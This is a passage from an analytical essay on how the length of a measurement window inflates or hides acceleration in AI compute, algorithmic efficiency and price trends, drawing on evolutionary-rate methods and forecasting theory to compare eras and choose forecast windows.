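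### More models and more years

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected data on 123 milestone systems dating from 1952 to 2022. They noticed that from late 2015 some companies trained models with 10 to 100 times the usual compute, so they fitted trends with and without these large models. The table gives doubling times with 95% confidence intervals.

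| Period | All models | Without the very large models |
|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 months (2.8 to 6.2) | 4.5 months (3.2 to 7.8) |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 4.5 months (3.3 to 7.1) | 4.2 months (3.1 to 6.0) |
| September 2012 to February 2022 | 5.7 months (4.9 to 6.8) | 5.7 months (5.0 to 6.8) |

The first row covers nearly the same period as OpenAI's analysis but includes twice as many models. Its doubling time of 3.7 months is close to OpenAI's, so OpenAI's small sample was not the main problem.

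The full correction raises the doubling time from 3.4 months to 5.7, which lowers the slope from 3.5 doublings a year to 2.1. Adding models within the original period accounts for a fifth of this drop. Extending the window to 2022 accounts for the rest, and removing the very large models after that changes nothing. But if we remove the very large models before extending the window, each of these two steps accounts for about two-fifths of the drop. The shares depend on the order because the very large models are near the end of OpenAI's window, where they affect the slope most.

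When Sevilla and colleagues kept only models that broke the record for compute, the doubling time for 2009 to 2016 was 7.2 months. This was longer than for all models, so the selection rule did not inflate the growth rate here, though it can in other cases. OpenAI's rate was high because a few exceptional training runs came just before the end of its window.

The table also shows faster growth in both shorter windows than in the whole period they make up. This can happen because separately fitted lines don't have to meet. With all models included, the first line ends at 10²¹ operations in December 2017 and the second starts 20 times lower, at 5 × 10¹⁹. The single line for the whole period is flatter because it spans that drop. This pattern resembles temporal scaling, but the confidence intervals overlap, and the boundary between the windows falls right after the AlphaGo runs.

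For the decades before 2010, Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 21.3 months, with an interval of 17.0 to 29.3, based on only 19 models. When OpenAI added older systems to its own analysis, it found a doubling time of about two years for 1959 to 2012. Growth since 2010 has been almost four times as fast. Window length cannot plausibly explain the difference, because the rate stays high across a 12-year window. The acceleration around 2010 was real and coincided with the rise of deep learning.

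### Was there a real slowdown?

Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* repeated the analysis in May 2024 with three times as many estimates. Training compute for notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, doubling every 5.9 months. The rate for the 27 months since February 2022 was only slightly higher, at 4.4-fold a year, but much less certain, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 11.8.

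Growth did slow at the frontier. Among models that ranked in the top ten for compute at release, compute grew 6.9-fold a year (2.8 doublings) up to June 2020, but 4.2-fold a year (2.1 doublings) from about 2018 onward. OpenAI's 2018 estimate was 3.5 doublings a year, which suggests that a real slowdown explains about half of the gap between that estimate and later frontier growth. This share is rough because the two windows overlap and OpenAI chose its models differently.

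Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that early experiments were small for the hardware of the time and could grow quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters. Its estimate of 4.2-fold recent growth excludes AlphaGo Zero and its close relative AlphaGo Master, two exceptional runs that made growth look too fast in 2018. Including them lowers the recent rate to 3.3-fold and makes growth look too slow, because they come at the start of the later window.

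Catching up can raise a growth rate, as it did for language models. Their compute grew 9.5-fold a year from June 2017 to May 2024, nearly as fast as OpenAI's original trend, but they started far below the largest systems in other fields. Growth among the largest language models slowed to about fivefold a year after mid-2020, when they caught up with those systems.

According to the latest estimate, in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% interval is fourfold to sixfold a year. For AI models in general, the estimate is 4.4-fold a year since 2010. On a log scale, the recent trend is only 9% steeper than the longer one, whereas METR's slope for time horizons since 2024 is about twice its slope for the whole record.

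GPT-4 came out 34 months after GPT-3. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, as in OpenAI's older trend, GPT-4 would have used a thousand times as much as GPT-3. It used about 67 times as much, which is between the results of fourfold annual growth (about 50 times) and fivefold annual growth (about 95 times).

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) starts from the observation that time horizons and research compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons. Time horizons have since grown faster without a similar change in the growth of training compute, so training compute is unlikely to explain the change. Growth in compute for experiments, which the model also counts, could still have contributed.

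Growth rates for chips swing more over short windows. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023, but it hardly changed until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the TPUs Broadcom shipped doubled in one quarter of 2026. That is 16-fold annualised growth, but part of it came from a switch to a more powerful chip, which will not recur every quarter.

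### Algorithmic efficiency

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured algorithmic efficiency in image classifiers. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, they took six models dating from 2012 to 2019 and trained each until it matched AlexNet. The newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, so the compute required halved about every 16 months.

OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* also includes examples of efficiency improving faster over shorter periods. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, beat a translation system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute. One year after AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero matched it with eight times less. Efficiency improved 3.9-fold a year over the three-year period and 8-fold over the one-year period, compared with 1.7-fold a year over seven years.

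These three rates look more like Gingerich's pattern than any of the other input data. But each short comparison starts with a landmark system and ends with the one that overtook it, so it must include a large improvement. The tasks also differ. Hernandez and Brown cited one much longer record, for software that solves optimisation problems. On fixed hardware, the software's running time halved every 13 months over 21 years, which is faster than the seven-year rate for image classifiers.

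A trend over a long window can also mislead if it measures the wrong task. In her 2020 forecast of advanced AI, Cotra relied mainly on the image-classifier result and adjusted its rate down to about 30% a year. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the actual rate at about 200% a year. It argues that matching AlexNet had become an easy task with little left to gain, while work at the frontier still offered large savings.

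*Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho, measured how well models predict text. EA Crux Project's *Algorithms (AI Capabilities)* reports that the paper used more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months (95% interval five to 14 months), a 2.8-fold reduction each year (range 1.8 to 5.3).

### When a large innovation falls inside the window

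Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce these gains by experiment. They removed innovations from a small Transformer to see how much compute each one saved, and compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older design. When they extrapolated their results to 2023 levels of compute, the innovations they studied gave a 3,360-fold gain since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year.

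| Source of the gain | Compute saved at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to Transformers (2017) | 352-fold |
| Better balance of model size and data (2022) | 3.7-fold |
| All other innovations studied | 2.6-fold |

Short windows can produce both the highest and the lowest rates, because two innovations supply 88% of the gain on a log scale. A window from 2018 to 2023 excludes the switch to Transformers. Even if it included all the smaller innovations, the total gain would be 3.7 × 2.6, or about 9.6-fold, which is 1.6-fold a year. The switch to Transformers gave a gain of about 77-fold at the scale of 2017, so a two-year window around it would show at least 8.8-fold a year.

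The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM also grows with scale, so a developer who keeps using the same Transformer design with more compute will appear to make algorithmic progress relative to an LSTM. In one such case, Gundlach and colleagues calculate a gain of 63% a year relative to LSTMs and none relative to an ordinary Transformer. Moving the start of a window past 2017 can therefore change the baseline as well as the dates. The exact figures are uncertain because the experiments used small models and the results for 2023 depend on extrapolating over several orders of magnitude.

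A competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, with the data and model size nearly fixed, provides a check. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach combined the competition's records with the original GPT-2 and found gains of 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026. The earlier experiments gave almost the same rate at that scale for 2012 to 2023. Over the shorter, later window of 2019 to 2023, they gave a lower rate of 1.3-fold a year, or 2.85-fold in total, because that window excludes the Transformer.

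### Are the newest efficiency estimates higher?

Recent estimates that use capability scores are much higher. Ho and colleagues' central estimate was sixfold a year, but they got about ninefold, with a range of threefold to 40-fold, when they looked only at frontier models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* found 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025.

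These figures might reflect a real acceleration, but they also cover more than the 2012 to 2023 estimates. MIRI's includes post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, which the earlier estimates mostly leave out. It also counts only models that reached a capability level with less compute than any earlier model, which favours unusually low compute estimates.

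Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026) found estimates ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% interval of twofold to 50-fold. Some fits through a handful of models have given 5¹²-fold a year, or about 244 million-fold, by annualising a fivefold saving between two models one month apart.

Ho thinks much of the efficiency gain comes from better training data, which the speed competition excludes. This could explain why the measured gain is 1.6-fold a year in the competition but tenfold when estimated from capability scores. It would not show whether better data has made efficiency improve faster than before or whether the older estimates left out the effect of data.

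### Prices for a fixed level of performance

The prices customers pay show the steepest trends. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that between April 2023 and March 2025 the price of AI output of a given quality fell by more than a factor of ten, and by different amounts for different tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites Cottier and colleagues, who found falls ranging from tenfold to 1,000-fold.

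The fastest of these yearly rates almost certainly come from short windows. If a price fell a thousandfold per year for the full 23 months, it would drop more than 500,000-fold, from $50 to less than a hundredth of a cent. The fast rates are also likely to be recent. A level of performance has no price until a model reaches it, so the price records for the most demanding levels are the shortest and start the latest. Few companies can offer such a level at first, and competition may then push its price down quickly.

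Short windows, recent dates and difficult tasks therefore occur together, much as short intervals and living animals do in evolutionary data. The price spread alone cannot show which of the three causes prices to fall fast.

*The Price of Progress* tried to isolate the gain from better methods by using only open models, to limit the effect of competition, and dividing out falling hardware prices. The remaining gain was about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that this is close to the 2.8-fold gain in the 2024 paper and to the fourfold gain guessed by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Much of the steepest price decline may therefore come from the market rather than from faster technical progress.

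A longer record shows a slower fall in cost, though it covers training a model instead of using one. Gundlach estimates that training GPT-2 cost $43,000 to $50,000 in 2019. In 2024 the researcher Andrej Karpathy matched the model for $672. The cost fell about 2.3-fold a year over those five years, mostly because hardware got cheaper.

### The rates side by side

The table orders the estimates by window length within each group. Each rate is the factor by which compute grows, efficiency improves or prices fall in a year.

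| Estimate | Period | Window | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training compute** | | | |
| Milestone models (Sevilla and colleagues) | 1952–2010 | 58 years | 1.5 |
| Notable models (Epoch AI) | 2010–2024 | 14 years | 4.1 |
| Milestone models (Sevilla and colleagues) | 2012–2022 | 9 years | 4.3 |
| Frontier language models (Epoch AI) | 2020–2026 | 6 years | 5 |
| Selected large systems (OpenAI) | 2012–2017 | 5 years | 11.5 |
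| Notable models (Epoch AI) | 2022–2024 | 2 years | 4.4 |
| **Efficiency** | | | |
| Optimisation software | 1996–2017 | 21 years | 1.9 |
| Text prediction, 2024 paper | 2012–2023 | 11 years | 2.8 |
| Text prediction, experiments | 2012–2023 | 11 years | 2.1 |
| Image classifiers | 2012–2019 | 7 years | 1.7 |
| Small language model, speed records | 2019–2026 | 7 years | 1.6 |
| Small language model, experiments | 2019–2023 | 4 years | 1.3 |
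| Translation | 2014–2017 | 3 years | 3.9 |
| Capability scores (MIRI) | 2023–2025 | 2 years | 16 to 60 |
| Go | 2017–2018 | 1 year | 8 |
| **Price** | | | |
| Training GPT-2 | 2019–2024 | 5 years | 2.3 |
| Using a model of fixed quality | 2023–2025 | up to 2 years | 10 to 1,000 |

The table supports a real acceleration in the growth of training compute around 2010, but no general inflation of the measured growth rate since then. Windows of two to 14 years give rates between 4.1 and 5, except for one that ends at AlphaGo Zero.

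The efficiency rows are less clear. Following De Lisle and Svensson's advice, we can plot the total change, counted in doublings, against the length of the window. On log axes, a slope of 1 means that the rate does not depend on the window. The slope for the nine rows is 0.5, with a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 1.1, using the log-scale midpoint of MIRI's range. Without MIRI's estimate, the slope is 0.7. We cannot distinguish inflation from acceleration with these data, and the rows differ in task and method as well as in window length.

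The price rows are consistent with both explanations. To distinguish between them, researchers would need to track the price of the same level of performance for several years and compare windows of equal length within that period.

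## How can rates from different eras be compared?

In the price and efficiency records, we cannot separate acceleration from the inflation of rates measured over short windows, because the shortest windows are mostly also the most recent. To avoid this problem, Gingerich proposes comparing two rates only if they cover equal lengths of time or equal amounts of change. Other methods relax this rule, but they need more data or stronger assumptions.

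### Windows of equal length

The simplest method is to compare the latest two years with every earlier two-year window, rather than with the average of the whole record. These windows are all the same length, so any difference in rate must have another cause.

METR scored six OpenAI and Anthropic models, from the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, on its January 2026 tasks. The best time horizon among them rose from 3.5 to 60 minutes between March 2023 and March 2025, or 4.1 doublings. Between November 2023 and November 2025 it rose from 3.6 to 320 minutes, or 6.5 doublings, so growth was 1.6 times as fast in the later window.

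The two windows share 16 months, so the whole difference between their rates comes from the eight months at either end that they do not share. There was almost no growth in the eight months in 2023, and there were 2.4 doublings in the eight months in 2025. Calculating more rates from overlapping windows therefore adds little independent evidence.

Few AI records are long enough to provide many separate windows. METR's begins in 2019 and contains fewer than four non-overlapping two-year windows. Even if the underlying rate of progress had not changed, the latest of four windows would be the fastest a quarter of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% would require 20 windows, or 40 years of data. It also matters how much faster the latest window is, but three earlier windows are too few to show how much two-year rates normally vary.

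Rates measured over windows of the same length can differ in how noisy they are. METR has scores for only three models from before GPT-4, so the rate for a window in those years depends on one or two models, while a recent window contains a dozen or more.

Another way to compare eras is to fix the amount of change instead of the length of the window, for example by timing each tenfold rise in the time horizon. But the window then ends as soon as one model reaches the target, so a single lucky score can shorten it.

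### Accumulated change against elapsed time

De Lisle and Svensson's advice to plot change directly against time also works for comparing eras. The analyst starts each era at zero and plots the doublings gained against the days elapsed. The era with the higher curve after the same number of days grew faster. Because this method doesn't divide by time, an error of half a doubling stays the same size at every interval.

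METR's time horizon rose by half a doubling in the 426 days between GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-4o (May 2024). It then rose by 3.6 doublings within 287 days of GPT-4o and by 6.0 within 560 days. GPT-4o's time horizon is uncertain. If it was ten minutes instead of five, one doubling would move from the second period to the first, but progress in the second would still be clearly faster.

The method can mislead when it combines different series. De Lisle and Svensson point out that their datasets pool many lineages, so the measured change can even shrink as the interval grows. Suppose researchers tracked one AI task for ten years, at one doubling a year, and another for two years, at five doublings a year. Both gained ten doublings. On a pooled plot, change looks unrelated to time, as it would in stasis, although both tasks improved steadily. Pooling efficiency estimates from image classifiers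 over seven years with those from Go over one year carries this risk.

### Log rate against log interval

Gingerich's own method uses every interval in a record. The researcher calculates the rate between each pair of samples, drops the sign, and plots the logarithm of the rate against the logarithm of the interval. The fitted line has the form

log R = log r − m × log I,

where R is the rate and I the interval. The slope, −m, helps distinguish a trend from a random walk or stasis. When the interval is one step, log I is zero, so the line gives r, the rate over a single step. In principle this allows a comparison between an era with only short intervals and one with only long intervals. Gingerich used it to estimate that both fossil and living populations typically change by about 0.2 standard deviations from one generation to the next.

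Dropping the sign can bias that estimate, as Falconer's mouse data show. In the lineages bred for large size, the signed rate averaged 0.111 haldanes over one generation, 0.110 over two and 0.111 over three, but the standard deviation fell from 0.385 over one generation to 0.212 over two. If the one-generation rates were roughly normally distributed, their average absolute value was about 0.32, almost three times the actual rate of increase in size. Gingerich recognises this bias and tries to reduce it by analysing positive and negative deviations separately.

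Sampling error is harder to remove. In 2012, Hunt simulated random walks under realistic fossil conditions and found that the method estimated the one-generation rate poorly. The estimates often reflected sampling error more than the pace of evolution. In some simulations, the samples were too far apart for any method to work.

Even a lineage that never evolves would seem to change, because samples of it differ by chance. With samples of 30 specimens, these differences alone would give the plot a slope of −1 and a one-step rate of roughly 0.2, about the rate Gingerich took as normal for evolution.

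Measurement error can make AI progress look faster over short intervals. If a score grows by 15 points a year and each reading has a typical error of 2 points, the rates between monthly readings average about 30 points a year, ignoring whether the score rose or fell. That is twice the true rate. It is safer to compare two eras over the same length of interval, one that the data for both eras cover.

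### Cultural and biological change

The anthropologist Charles Perreault used the method in this safer way in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* to find out whether human technology changes faster than animal bodies do. His cultural data were measurements of artefacts, such as arrowhead length, pottery thickness and house length. He fitted one line to the cultural rates and another to the biological rates, then compared the lines at the same time interval.

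| Interval | Technologies (darwins) | Animals (darwins) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| About one month | 76,104 | 76,104 | 1.0 |
| One year | 21,989 | 14,707 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 years | 349 | 61 | 5.7 |

Technology changed faster than animals did over any interval longer than about a month. How much faster depends on the interval, because the slopes differ (−0.60 for technology and −0.79 for animals). Over a thousand years, a typical artefact changed in size by 42% and a typical animal by 6%.

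Perreault also found that rates of cultural change are lower in older periods. He attributes at least part of this apparent speedup to the measurements, because the intervals between datable finds grow longer further back in time.

He lists several limits. Archaeologists may fail to recognise a rapidly changing artefact as a descendant of the earlier one, so the fastest cultural changes may be missing. Some of the fast biological changes may be bodily responses to the environment rather than evolution. Artefact sizes may also be a poor guide to other parts of culture, such as institutions.

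A later study led by the biologist Armand Leroi found no such gap for modern culture. According to Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution*, his team analysed 17,094 hit songs, 2,210 car models, 2,203 novels and 170,577 medical articles. Their traits changed about as fast as those of Darwin's finches and other well-studied animals.

In Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020), Perreault objected that these animals have generations of about a year. He thinks a fair comparison needs a species that lives as long as humans do. Leroi replied that a pop song also has a generation of about a year, if its offspring are the songs it inspires. He conceded that his data included no computers or phones, which he expects would have changed very fast.

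Their disagreement is partly about which unit of time to use. Rates per year and rates per generation can rank the same two things differently, even over windows of equal length. AI progress per year could speed up while progress per model release slowed down, if companies released models more often.

### Fitting a process and comparing its parameters

Harmon and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rate. A summary rate is the net change divided by time. A parameter rate comes from fitting a model of the process, such as a random walk, and should not depend on the interval if the model is right.

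Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, fitted such a model to the costs of technologies. They collected data on 66 technologies, from chemicals and milk to transistors and solar panels, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Their model is a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ.

Here yₜ is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and nₜ is a random shock. The standard deviation of the shocks, K, is the volatility. In this model, an unusually good year lowers the cost permanently. Analysts who fit an ordinary trend line assume instead that the cost returns to the line.

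In a random walk, the best estimate of the drift over m years is the last value minus the first, divided by m, and its standard error is K/√m. Extra readings within the window do not make the estimate more precise. The difference between the drifts of two m-year windows has a standard error of K√(2/m). Each window therefore has to last 8K²/μ² years for a doubling of the drift, from μ to 2μ, to equal two standard errors. The last column below applies this formula to Farmer and Lafond's estimates.

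| Technology | Years of data | Drift | Volatility | Years per window to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 | −0.50 | 0.24 | 2 |
| Hard disk drives | 20 | −0.58 | 0.32 | 2 |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 37 | −0.45 | 0.38 | 6 |
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −0.84 | 0.83 | 8 |
| Solar panels | 34 | −0.10 | 0.15 | 18 |

These figures are optimistic, because years of fast progress tend to follow one another. With the correlation between successive years that best matched Farmer and Lafond's data, each window would need to be almost twice as long. Technologies that improve faster also tend to improve less steadily, so changes in their pace are not necessarily easier to detect.

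Farmer and Lafond tested the model by forecasting the past. For each technology they went to each possible year, estimated the drift from the latest five yearly changes, and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. The model predicts that the average squared error at a horizon of τ years grows in proportion to

τ + τ²/m.

The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from the error in the estimated drift, which the forecast repeats every year. The two are equal when the horizon is as long as the window, and at longer horizons the second is larger. With a five-year window, the typical forecast error should be 2.9 times the one-year error after five years, 5 times after ten and 9 times after 20.

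The actual errors grew in nearly this way, although the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. When Farmer and Lafond lengthened the window from four to 16 years, the errors shrank about as much as they would if the drift were constant. For most of these technologies, then, much of the difference in rates between eras was probably noise.

That conclusion may not hold for every technology. Excluding the 13 that showed no clear improvement biases the sample towards steady progress, since a technology that improved and then stalled is more likely to be excluded. Most of the records are also short, and Farmer and Lafond cite studies in which computers improved at an accelerating rate over longer periods.

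Progress might depend on something other than time. Wright's law, for example, relates a technology's cost to the total amount produced so far, so a rise in production could explain a faster fall in cost. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that this approach forecast costs only slightly better than a time trend. When one method's forecast was far off, the other's was usually off in the same direction.

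The main danger of fitting a process is choosing the wrong one. In simulations, Hunt accurately recovered the parameters of a trend, a random walk or stasis at any sample spacing, but only when he fitted the model that had generated the data. With the wrong model, the estimated parameter again depends on the interval. De Lisle and Svensson add that the two kinds of rate are not sharply distinct, because even the haldane is a parameter rate if selection is constant and directional.

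### Economic growth over thousands of years

Economists who study very long-run growth work with estimates of world output that are centuries or millennia apart for the ancient world and a year apart for the modern one. In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson described two million years of output as three exponential growth modes, which he called hunting, farming and industry, each growing about a hundred times as fast as the one before. In 2020 David Roodman fitted a random process to output estimates from 10,000 BCE onward. In his model, growth tends to speed up as the economy gets larger.

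A growth rate averaged over centuries correctly measures net growth, because declines offset gains, but it hides booms. Suppose an ancient economy grew by 2% a year for 50 years and then shrank by 1.9% a year for the next 50. Its average growth over the century was only about 0.03% a year. A modern economy that grows by 3% a year is growing about 100 times as fast as that average, but only 1.5 times as fast as the ancient economy grew during its boom.

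Growth still accelerates when the windows compared are equally long. World output grew by about 3% a year over the twentieth century, while estimates for ancient centuries are usually below 0.1% a year. The twentieth-century rate was therefore at least 30 times the typical ancient rate.

Roodman's model handles unevenly spaced data better than a simple comparison of yearly rates, because it gives a probability for the change over an interval of any length. The early data are still uncertain, however. Nobody measured world output in 5000 BCE, so the figures depend largely on rough estimates of population and assumptions about income per person. It is also unclear which growth process to assume, because Hanson's separate modes and Roodman's continuous acceleration can both describe the past while implying different futures. The same problem arises when broken lines and smooth curves are fitted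 to AI capabilities.

### Testing old and new systems with the same instrument

None of these methods helps if the unit of measurement changes between eras. Farmer and Lafond call finding constant units a "ubiquitous problem". A kilowatt-hour of electricity is the same in every decade, but televisions get better, so the fall in their price understates the progress.

The most direct way to compare rates of AI progress from different eras is to run old models on new tests, as METR did when it re-scored some older models in January 2026. If the estimated difficulty of the whole test is wrong, the error affects old and new models alike and cancels out of the comparison.

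Re-testing has practical limits. Companies withdraw old models, and the oldest may be too weak to score above zero on a test built for the newest. New models given an old test may score too close to the maximum to be told apart, and they may have seen the answers during training. Even a successful re-test measures something slightly different if the old model runs with modern software around it, since nobody could have used it that way when it came out.

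The alternative is to link different tests through models tested on both, as the ECI does, but each link adds error. If four links have independent errors of 2 points each, the combined error is typically 4 points, which makes a rate measured over four years uncertain by one point a year.

The effect of a linking error on measured rates depends on its kind as well as its size. If a link places all scores on the new test 3 points too high, the record shows a false jump when the test changes, but the slopes on either side are still correct. If the link stretches the new scale by 25%, every later rate is 25% too high, and lengthening the window within the new era does not correct the error. This false acceleration looks the same as a real one until someone tests models from both eras on the same tasks.

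### Jumps measured in years of earlier progress

A sudden advance has no meaningful rate, because the rate depends on how short a window the analyst chooses. The research group AI Impacts instead measures the size of such a discontinuity by how many years early the advance came. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives the example of a technology that has been improving by two units a year and last stood at 600 units, then reaches 800 five years later. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old pace but took only five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

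AI Impacts (2019) gathered around ninety suggestions of sudden technological change and examined 38 trends in detail. It measured each jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate it equaled, and found 88 jumps of at least ten years, including 39 of at least a century. Of those 39, 14 broke clearly from a well-established trend. Ten events produced these 14 jumps. One was the arrival of nuclear weapons, which raised the energy released per weight of explosive by about 7,000 years of progress. Large, clear jumps appeared in 32% of the trends, which is a rough upper limit for technology in general because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

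Measuring in years of progress at the earlier rate makes jumps in ship size and superconductors comparable, but the result depends heavily on that rate. The slower the earlier progress, the more years the same jump represents. When the superconductor YBCO set a temperature record in 1987, AI Impacts counted the advance as 140 years of progress. Records had been rising by about 0.41 kelvin a year, and afterwards they rose by about 5.7. At the later rate, the same advance would have equaled ten years.

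The result also depends on the choice of curve and metric. AI Impacts found 11 discontinuities in the tonnage of British warships when it assumed linear or exponential growth, and none when it fitted a hyperbola, which allows for acceleration. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, but only 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest freestanding structure still standing. The first trend was almost flat because few taller structures had been built in the millennia since the pyramids.

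In AI, the investigation found no discontinuity of ten years or more in chess ratings from 1984 to 2018, or for AlexNet, the image classifier that helped start the deep-learning boom. The competition AlexNet entered had run twice before, in 2010 and 2011, so the earlier results show only one year of progress. To count as ten years of progress at that pace, AlexNet would have needed to improve on the 2011 winner by about ten times as much as that winner had improved on the 2010 one. A threshold in years is therefore very hard to reach in a young field that is already moving fast.

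A striking jump in score can equal only a few months of progress at the trend rate. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above a trend that rose by 13.6 points a year, so it arrived about five months early.

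## Which window should forecasts and safety rules use?

A forecaster has to choose one rate of growth to extend into the future. A short window gives a noisy rate, while a long window gives an outdated one if growth has sped up. When growth accelerates smoothly, forecasters can calculate the window that best balances these two errors. For scores like the ECI, it is a little over a year.

### The best length for a fitted line

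Suppose that the growth rate of a capability score rises by *a* points a year every year. An analyst fits a line to the last *T* years of scores to estimate the current rate. The fitted slope equals the growth rate at the middle of the window, so it is too low by *aT*/2. It also has a random error with a variance of about 12*s*²/(*nT*²), where *n* is the number of scores and *s* the typical error in each. If *m* record-setting models come out each year, *n* is *mT*, and the expected squared error is

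(aT/2)² + 12s²/(mT³).

A longer window increases the first term and reduces the second. The sum is lowest where its derivative is zero, which gives

T⁵ = 72s² / (ma²).

With an acceleration of 5 points a year per year, an error of 2 points per score and six models a year, *T*⁵ is 1.92, so *T* is 1.14 years, or about 14 months. The table shows the errors in points a year for several windows.

| Window | Too low by | Typical random error | Combined error |
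|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.3 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| 9 months | 1.9 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| 14 months | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| 24 months | 5.0 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| 36 months | 7.5 | 0.5 | 7.5 |

Any window from 9 to 22 months has a combined error within 30% of the lowest possible, so the exact length matters little within that range. The best length also changes slowly with the inputs, because it depends on a fifth root. Doubling the number of models would shorten it to 12 months, and doubling the error per score would lengthen it to 18. That error may well be growing, since Kinniment and colleagues warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

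A forecast needs the future growth rate. If the acceleration continues, average growth over the coming year will be *a*/2 higher than growth today, so the fitted slope is too low by *a*(*T* + 1)/2. The larger error in the slope shortens the best window only to 12 months, but it raises the combined error to 5.7 points a year.

### When the formula fails

The formula requires the acceleration, which is harder to estimate than the rate. Fitting a quadratic curve to two years of scores from the example gives an estimated acceleration with a standard deviation of about 4 points a year per year, almost as large as the true value of 5. The ECI's growth rose from about 8 to 15 points a year between two windows whose midpoints are roughly two years apart. If the change was gradual, the acceleration was about 3.5 points a year per year and the best window is 16 months. But Epoch AI could not determine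 from its tests on later models whether the change was gradual.

Jumps cause larger errors. A 6-point jump in the middle of a 14-month window adds 7.7 points a year to the fitted slope, twice the combined error in the table. Some of that increase belongs in the forecast if such jumps recur, but the forecast could be badly wrong if the jump came from an unusually large training run. Todd notes that Claude Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times larger. A company that increases its training compute this much gets future capabilities early but can't repeat the increase every time, so growth may be slower after the jump than before it.

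The formula also assumes that the errors are independent. Models tested on the same benchmarks share some errors, so six scores may contain only as much information as two independent ones. In that case the best window is 17 months.

### Using data from before a break

If growth changed suddenly, the obvious choice is to start the window at the break. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, proved that this is not always best. They studied regression models whose coefficients change at a known date, and wrote the expected squared forecast error as

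σ² (1 + B + E).

Here σ² is the variance of the unpredictable shocks. B is the squared bias from using data generated under the old coefficients, and E comes from estimating the coefficients with limited data. Starting the window earlier never reduces B, but it reduces E if the old data are no noisier than the new. Pesaran and Timmermann found that the best window includes more old data when the break is small, when the noise increased at the break, or when few observations have arrived since.

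Suppose an analyst knows the old trend in AI scores exactly, gets a new score every two months with an error of 2 points, and forecasts with a weighted average of the old slope and the slope since the break. If growth truly rose by δ points a year and the new slope has a standard error of *e*, the squared error is lowest when the old slope has a weight of *e*²/(*e*² + δ²).

| Months since the break | Weight on the old slope if growth rose by 5 points a year | Weight if growth rose by 15 points a year |
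|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 39% |
| 4 | 54% | 11% |
| 6 | 29% | 4% |
| 12 | 6% | 1% |

Even if progress has doubled from 15 to 30 points a year, a forecaster with two months of new data should still give the old trend about two-fifths of the weight. After a year of new data, the old trend should get hardly any weight, whether or not progress has doubled.

In practice, nobody knows the size of the break or its exact date. Pesaran and Timmermann therefore compared several methods in simulations, with 5,000 runs for each setup. One method estimates the date of the break and discards the earlier data. Another, cross-validation, tries many starting dates and keeps the one that best predicted the most recent observations. A third, pooling, makes a forecast from every possible starting date and averages the forecasts.

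No method was best in every case. Large breaks were easy to date, and using only later data worked well. When the break was small, pooling, or averaging over windows, did particularly well. With no break, using the whole record was best, but pooling increased the squared error by only two or three percent. A forecaster who is unsure whether a trend has changed can therefore average over windows and lose little accuracy if it hasn't.

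Calculating the best mixture of old and new data from the estimated size and date of the break usually did slightly worse than discarding the old data, because those estimates were too poor. In series of 100 observations with a large break after the 75th, the program placed the break after the 62nd on average. AI records are much shorter, so a forecaster has even less reason to trust a precisely calculated mixture.

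The window is harder to choose when the growth rate has changed several times. If growth keeps rising from one period to the next, old data become less and less useful, but if growth returns to its earlier rate, the oldest data may predict better than the newest.

### How much the choice changes a forecast

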